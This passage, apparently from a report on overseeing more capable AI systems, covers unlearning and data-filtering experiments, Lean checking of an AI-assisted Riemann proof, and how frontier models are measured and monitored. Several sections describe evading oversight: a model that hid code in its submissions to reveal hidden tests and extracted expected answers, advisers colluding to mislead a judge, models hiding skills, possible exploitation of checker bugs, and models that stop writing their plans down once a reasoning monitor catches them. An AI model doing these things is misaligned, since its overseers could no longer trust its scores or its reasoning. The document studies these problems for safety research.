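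But the models probably did well because the answers were in their training text. An overseer's judgement matters most when it does not already know the answer, and the evidence for those cases is less encouraging. Gemma's accuracy fell below 50 per cent after it heard both sides, and Jiang and colleagues' judges approved nearly everything their advisers agreed on. Such a judge would offer almost no protection if two advisers agreed to mislead it.

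Copies of a single overseer model also share nearly all their mistakes, while human raters share only some, and a system in training has many opportunities to find one of them. If that system then judges its successor, the mistake can pass to the next generation, just as the student in the house-price example kept its teacher's overestimate.

People could keep a role by testing the AI overseers instead of checking all the work themselves. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. This is a sensible precaution, and developers can already take it for mathematics and programming. But it requires questions with known answers, and they have not shown that a pair of models that passes on programming problems will judge an experimental design equally well. To test that directly, people would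 need to know which designs were good, and if they could reliably tell, they would have less need of the AI overseer.

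## Experiments on removing capabilities from models

A developer who doubts that any overseer can judge a system's work may prefer a system that can't do certain things at all. Bostrom thought that stunting a system in this way would leave it either too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe. Researchers have since tested a selective version, in which a model loses its knowledge of one subject, such as virology, and keeps everything else.

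### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model worse at a chosen subject. Measuring it on dangerous subjects requires questions that are safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, leaving out anything sensitive. A model that scores badly probably lacks the background to help with an attack, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the facts together.

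Their unlearning method, now usually called RMU, changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They gave the model one prompt describing it as an expert in a subject and another describing it as a novice, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then trained the model to shift its activations in the novice's direction on dangerous text and keep them unchanged on ordinary text. The training minimises

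$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x_f)-(M_0(x_f)+c\,h)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\rVert^2.$$

Here *M*₀ and *M* are the activations of the original and the altered model, $x_f$ is dangerous text, $x_r$ is ordinary text and *h* is the novice's direction. A larger *c* pushes the model further along *h*, and a larger α protects its other abilities more. Later versions use a random direction instead of *h*.

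| Model | Biology questions | Computer security questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | 65.5% to 29.3% | 42.9% to 24.9% | 58.5% to 57.0% |
| Yi (34 billion parameters) | 76.3% to 30.9% | 45.8% to 29.2% | 72.9% to 69.0% |

A model that guessed would score 25 per cent. The models lost only a little general knowledge overall, but they lost more in related subjects, forgetting much of their introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

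O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. Someone who knew no biology could therefore beat both unlearned models. Their low scores suggest that RMU disrupts a model on these subjects instead of making it ignorant of them.

Li and colleagues tested the unlearned model for leftover knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the right answer from its activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded against the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, neither test changes the model's parameters.

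### Hidden skills and absent skills

Suppressed skills often return after modest further training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on biology and computer security questions, and the version unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their other abilities too.

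*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge eventually returned after every unlearning method it tested, though at different speeds. This alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, since a model that had never seen the material would also learn it eventually. A skill counts as hidden, rather than absent, if it returns much faster than a model without it could learn it from scratch.

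The evidence that unlearning hid a skill rather than removed it is better when the skill returns without being taught. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that have unlearned a text can start reproducing it after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on either biology or computer security also restored knowledge of the other, but training on irrelevant text did not.

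*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an edit that stopped a model from producing a secret. One step of training brought the secret back, and a probe could read it perfectly all along. The paper concludes that a secret that returns so quickly "was not removed". A probe can show that a secret is still present, but its failure to find one proves little. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing in one kind of model, yet retraining later restored the lost capability in models of that kind.

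Newer methods may withstand retraining better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with one that had never seen the material, and the model produced by its best method stayed close to that one throughout a short retraining. Knowledge suppressed with RMU still rebounded, though less sharply with the paper's new way of updating the parameters. Retraining can also undo unlearning in models trained to reason at length. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used two such models, QwQ and R1, and in one test the unwanted behaviour appeared in 2 to 3 per cent of cases after retraining on ten examples and in 88 per cent after twenty-five.

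The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that safety training often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. This is probably why so little retraining is enough to bring them back.

### Leaving the subject out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove dangerous biology, because knowledge can't be hidden in a model that never learned it. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms and flagged those containing at least two. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.4 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model checked the documents flagged for the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power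 as training.

The unfiltered model got about half the WMDP biology questions right. On a harder version that keeps models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

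O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to retrain a model could probably train it for more than 10,000 steps, but they think good data on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to get than computing power. They also tried teaching the model false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score.

An Anthropic experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model, whose exact size they did not give. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model had scored 8.7 points above chance and lost 2.9 of them. Other abilities showed no significant drop. However, the model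 started so close to chance that its score had little room to fall, and they left retraining to future work.

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. One classifier was the best at recognising dangerous documents in a test on artificial documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter.

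A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will also miss unwanted text inside the documents it accepts. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it still learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

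The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The largest filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. An RMU model of the same size needed one-thirteenth as much retraining as the filtered model to recover its medical ability.

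Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering gets more effective as models grow. But they measure this by comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones, and the filtered models also improved at medicine as they grew, only more slowly. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. The trend may therefore be less reassuring to a developer who cares about a model's absolute capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists it as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

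### Confining a skill to parts that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the relevant text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that might work even when some of that text is unlabeled. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every parameter in the network. Gradient routing limits which parameters an example may adjust, so that text on a chosen subject mostly changes one region of the network. The developer then deletes that region.

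The first experiment tested routing on a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The goal was to remove what the model had learned from stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at other stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining.

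They then tried to remove virology from a model of 700 million parameters by routing 20 words related to it. They measured the effect by the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts text less well. Deleting the region the words were routed to raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so it initially harmed general ability more than virology. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the method had removed a little that was specific to virology.

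Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. To remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, they did the following:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part could change.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
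4. They trained on the remaining articles normally.
5. At the end, they set the reserved part to zero.

Articles in the fourth group may contain some passages about biology. Once the reserved part predicts biology well, it corrects most of the errors on those passages, so the rest of the network learns less biology from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. Although 144 million tokens of Spanish had gone unlabelled, after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it.

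The biology model needed 350 steps of retraining to predict biology text as well as a model that had learned it normally. A model treated with RMU needed 50. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325, and one also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 350. The method therefore matched strict filtering while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed 5 to 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability. The models were too small to test on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well they predicted text. One training run also produces two models, with and without the reserved part, and a developer could offer the one with the reserved part only to trusted users.

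### Copying only what the model shows

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. In the experiments on weak teachers, the student could learn its teacher's mistakes because they appeared in the labels. A skill that unlearning has hidden doesn't appear in the outputs, so the student can't learn it by imitating them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student model with random starting parameters, trained to imitate an unlearned model, learned its useful abilities without the suppressed ones. The random start matters, because when they took a model that already had the skill and trained it to imitate one that had never had it, the skill still came back after a few steps of retraining.

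Training a new student takes a lot of compute, so they also tried adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training the damaged copy to imitate the original. This also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining. The method is practical because developers already use distillation to make cheaper models, but these tests are much less demanding than those on filtered models.

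### Removing topics from a more intelligent system

Researchers count an experiment as a success when the model loses its knowledge of the chosen subject and keeps its other abilities. So even perfect removal leaves the intelligence gap unchanged everywhere else. A system that knows no virology may still plan, persuade and write software better than its overseers.

A filtered model may also be able to look up the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. A safeguard added after training prevented models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the model. This is somewhat reassuring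 about malicious users, but not about a system that has its own aims and access to a library.

Bostrom worried that a more intelligent system could deduce missing facts from the data it had. These experiments hardly test this, because the filtered models in the retraining tests had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and even the unfiltered one missed half the biology questions. Like most people, these models probably could not have rediscovered virology on their own. A system that could do original research in biology might be able to, because such research consists largely of working out what nobody has written down.

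Some skills are also too useful to remove. Cloud and colleagues note that knowing biology includes knowing much of what is needed to make biological weapons. The overlap is even greater in programming, because finding a security flaw takes the same skill whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. Removing that skill would take away much of a programming assistant's commercial value.

Removal works best on facts that are specific and hard to work out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, better than tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its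 developers. This might delay a system that would otherwise read about its overseers' weaknesses, although a capable enough system could think of many of those strategies itself.

Retraining also lets overseers check whether a skill is really missing without following the system's reasoning. Mahran's theory implies that a model's answers alone can't show whether it lacks a skill or is pretending to lack it. If the developer retrains the model and the skill returns almost at once, it was there. If the skill returns no faster than in a model that never had it, it was probably absent. But the developer must know which skill to test for, and a more intelligent system may have skills nobody has thought of.

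## Chess, Go and mathematics, where machines already exceed their judges

In chess, Go and mathematics, machines now do things that the best human experts cannot, and people have had to decide how far to trust them.

### Chess

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and people could still improve on a computer's play. *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on scientific discoveries by AI, recalls a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat every rival. The essay claims that a human partner added nothing to an engine's play after that. If so, an overseer who could overrule such an engine would mostly replace good moves with worse ones.

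Players trust chess engines because an engine that beats everyone must be choosing good moves, however it chooses them. A player who doubts a particular move can try the alternatives and watch the engine refute each one, but a list of refutations is a poor explanation. A coach might say that a rook move keeps the enemy knight out of the centre, a reason the pupil can remember in other games. The engine may provide only millions of variations. In an extreme case, a database of perfect play for positions with seven pieces contains a forced mate that takes 549 moves, most of which look aimless even to grandmasters.

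In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before each move, and the researchers looked for patterns in its internal activations that distinguished the continuations it selected from the ones it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped concepts that people already seemed to use. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped it with other positions of the same kind.

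Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They solved a first set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, although nobody had explained the concepts in words. At least part of AlphaZero's lead was therefore knowledge that people could learn.

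The experiment cannot show how large that part is. It had only four participants, some of whom may have improved through practice, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched AlphaZero's. They had also deliberately chosen concepts that a weaker player could learn.

### Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, who came to admire it only later. An overseer who had to approve every move in advance might well have rejected it.

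Human players learned a good deal from such programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also tried new moves more often, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of the improvement may come from players memorising the openings that programs play, which a program would grade highly.

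The programs also had weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo by steering the program into a kind of position that it misjudged. People then learned the trick and used it against superhuman programs.

This is partly encouraging for overseers, because a much weaker player can beat a stronger one after enough practice against a copy of it that does not learn. However, KataGo's excellent record had not revealed the weakness, so anyone who trusted the program because of that record would have trusted it in those positions too.

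### A proof without a paper

Mathematics has no final score, so traditionally a person had to read a proof to check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude and that nobody could read from beginning to end.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. If true, it limits how irregularly the primes can occur. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

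Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. It included around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge claimed a proof of both the original hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

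Alpöge also published a four-page note about the idea. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, with a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his own account of its contribution "might make zero sense". His timeline for the work covers about six weeks. Evidently, even an expert who takes part from the start can lose track of the argument.

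Many newspapers reported that a written version would run to 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said this figure was a joke. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

### How Lean checked it

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, you can call them 2*m* and 2*n* and rewrite their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel confirms that each step follows from a rule. If you write 2*mn* instead, it rejects the proof, however convincing your explanation. The check doesn't depend on why you chose those steps, so the kernel can check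 proofs by an author far more intelligent than anyone who uses it.

Acceptance by the kernel is still not quite enough. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted on his blog eight days before Alpöge's announcement, sets out four tests for such claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them and declared "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release:

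1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** An author could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove it. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that took the statement directly from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
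4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

The fourth test matters because a kernel can have bugs, and a system trying to get its proof accepted may look for them. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unprompted, but Lean's developers took the possibility seriously. Different people have written checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner's checker, con-leche, and another called con-ron each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

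A Lean file is also a computer program and could contain malicious code. The volunteers therefore ran the checkers on an inert export, which records the steps of the proof without the code that produced them.

The announcement came slightly before the checking was complete. Maier reported on the morning of 22 November that some of the longest runs, including Lean's own kernel on the full export, had not finished, though Lean had already accepted every file separately and four other kernels had accepted the export. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof passed all six kernels the next day, after five hours. Confidence in the result therefore no longer depends on the original 17 million lines.

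### What people still had to judge

People had to read Mathlib's definition to check that it matched what Riemann meant, because the kernels could not check this. All the checkers used the same definition, so none would have caught a mistake in it. Fortunately, the definition was short, and Alpöge had not written it.

There was also an indirect way to test it. Maier mentions that volunteers combined the proof with earlier work to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis:

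$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\ln\ln n\quad\text{for every whole number } n>5040.$$

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and $e^{\gamma}$ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,877. A wrong definition of the zeta function would be unlikely to lead to this fact about ordinary division.

People must also decide which assumptions to allow. Alpöge's theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, but a later extension does not. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions. The code for this extension compiles but takes three published theorems as axioms. Until someone confirms that the code states those theorems correctly, the result is less secure than Alpöge's.

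OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 was harder to judge. According to Xena, only about 45 per cent of them came with any Lean code. People have to check the remaining 400 or so themselves, and by mid-November a sign error had led to the retraction of three of these. Nobody can calculate an error rate from three retractions without knowing how many of the others have been read carefully.

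No one had systematically applied the four tests to the manuscripts that did come with code, either. Mathlib may have no statement of a little-known theorem to compare with the AI's, so an expert has to read the AI's statement. That takes a few minutes for a single famous problem, but hundreds of unfamiliar theorems require many different experts. Lean greatly reduces overseers' work, but what remains can still take more time than they have.

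### Knowing that it is right and knowing why

Computer checks can give better assurance than human readers that an important proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99 per cent sure. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

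The Association for Human Mathematics nevertheless objected to the Riemann announcement in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written before the Lean and Mathlib communities reported. It argued that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, and that nobody could claim to understand it or be responsible for it. The first complaint now looks weak, because ordinary refereeing doesn't give mathematicians full certainty. The others are stronger, because if an engineer relies on a theorem and something goes wrong, a checker cannot show which part of the argument applied to the case.

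People can also understand a proof before they have strong assurance that it is correct. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. People wrote no mathematics for the project beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The agents took eleven days and produced 13 million lines of code. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, ran the standard checks himself, but he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports. People already knew why the theorem was true, so they gained only a more reliable check.

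The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked, and people are now trying to understand why it works. Someone reading one line of Lean every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about 16 years to finish the original proof and about 26 days to finish the shortened one. Much of the difficulty was therefore the proof's length, which AI helped to cut in less than a week. Reading every line would still not be enough to understand the argument. IThome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* notes that no mathematician had read the shortened proof through when it appeared.

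Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. Root.cz mentions two further expositions of more than 1,000 pages each, which AI systems also helped to write and no independent person has fully reviewed. A kernel can check the proof, but it cannot check whether these English explanations of it are accurate, so a reader could be convinced by one that leaves out the difficult part.

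Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Johan Commelin's team checked a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had some doubts about his own proof. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze later called Lean an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument. But the code has to be well organised to help readers in this way. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a hurried attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

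The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, wants understanding as well as correctness. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement historic, predicted that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation.

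An overseer who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on Lean's check. The overseer needs to understand the result when they have to apply it to a new case, notice that it answers the wrong question or decide what to investigate next.

### Which fields have a checker

Software is the field closest to mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that programs would work as intended. A programmer can state what a program should do and prove that it always does so. The hard part is then stating every requirement. If the only requirement is that a program return a list in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a program that runs a hospital, a complete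 list of such requirements might be too long for anyone to check.

In most sciences, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is an experiment. Asimov Press gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for about 70 years without fully understanding how it works. They trust it because of a long series of trials, and could test an oracle's drug in the same way. Unlike a proof, however, a trial covers only a sample of cases. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26 per cent chance of including such a death. Trials also take years, so an AI that proposed a thousand drugs a week would soon produce more than people could test.

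Asimov Press worries that discoveries made by AI could be lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret. It proposes new archives for these discoveries and separate AI systems to explain them to people. This might help with gaps in volume and knowledge. But it would also give the explaining system considerable influence over what people believe, and people would have the same trouble checking its explanations as they have with the guides to the Riemann proof.

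The philosopher Eric Schliesser expects human experts to become more valuable. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), he argues that an answer is fragile when nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and that checking will take more work as AI uses up the easy problems. The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample, since volunteers checked an extremely hard result in about a day. Schliesser's argument seems stronger for fields without a proof-checking kernel, where a skilled person still has to examine the answer itself.

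Progress may also be fastest in fields where answers are easiest to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. A reliable test also lets developers train a model without rewarding it for human approval, a reward that Wen and colleagues found could teach a model to mislead its raters. Overseers might then see AI systems do excellent work in mathematics and programming and trust them just as much with economic policy or military strategy, where no comparable test exists.

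The same difficulty arises when an AI system proposes a design for its successor and claims that the successor is safe. Lean could check a proof of that claim if someone had first defined "safe" formally. Mathematicians already have such a definition for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement they have agreed on for more than 160 years.

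## How well frontier systems can still be measured and monitored

Nobody has a formal definition of "safe" for an AI system, so a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, then monitor what it does in use. Both the testing and the monitoring became harder during 2026.

### Time horizons

One of the best-known measurements of the most capable models comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model by the length of task it can complete. The 50 per cent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

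$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

METR estimates how long a task must be, in the time it takes people, for a model to fail half the time. It says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long. According to METR's January 2026 update, only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. A reliable estimate needs plenty of tasks around the estimated length, and for the best models the curve now extends beyond most of the data.

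Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR scored these attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
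|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do.

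METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Two reanalyses suggest that METR's chart of time horizons is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what any one model can do, which is what someone deciding whether to release that model needs to know. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in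 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the figures for how long the tasks take people, some of which are only estimates. A systematic error in these figures as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November, and the title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as ["getting harder to measure"].

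*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks cover more of what matters in research, but a program can't grade all of them, so measurement again depends on human judges.

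Those judges are already short of time. METR's runs should take about a day, but checking them for cheating and other problems usually extends an evaluation to a week or two. METR's page of time horizons, whose latest listed update is from May 2026, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon.

### Errors in the tests

A test also stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and how researchers wrote a harder set called Humanity's Last Exam. When the new exam appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 per cent.

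Harder test questions are also harder to write correctly. The research group Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up 16 per cent of the set, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score only 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might do better by remembering what a faulty test expects than by writing a correct program.

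### Reading a model's reasoning

A developer can also monitor how a model reaches its answers. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another model can read this text and alert people if it contains, for example, a plan to cheat.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. A language model can do only a limited number of steps before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. A harmful plan that needs many steps should therefore leave some trace in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

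Neither reason is guaranteed to last. When developers reward only the final answer, nothing in the training requires the reasoning to stay readable. A future model might also reason in internal numbers instead of text. And if a monitor catches a model planning to cheat and the developer penalises such thoughts until the alerts stop, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may only have stopped writing about it. OpenAI has therefore tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

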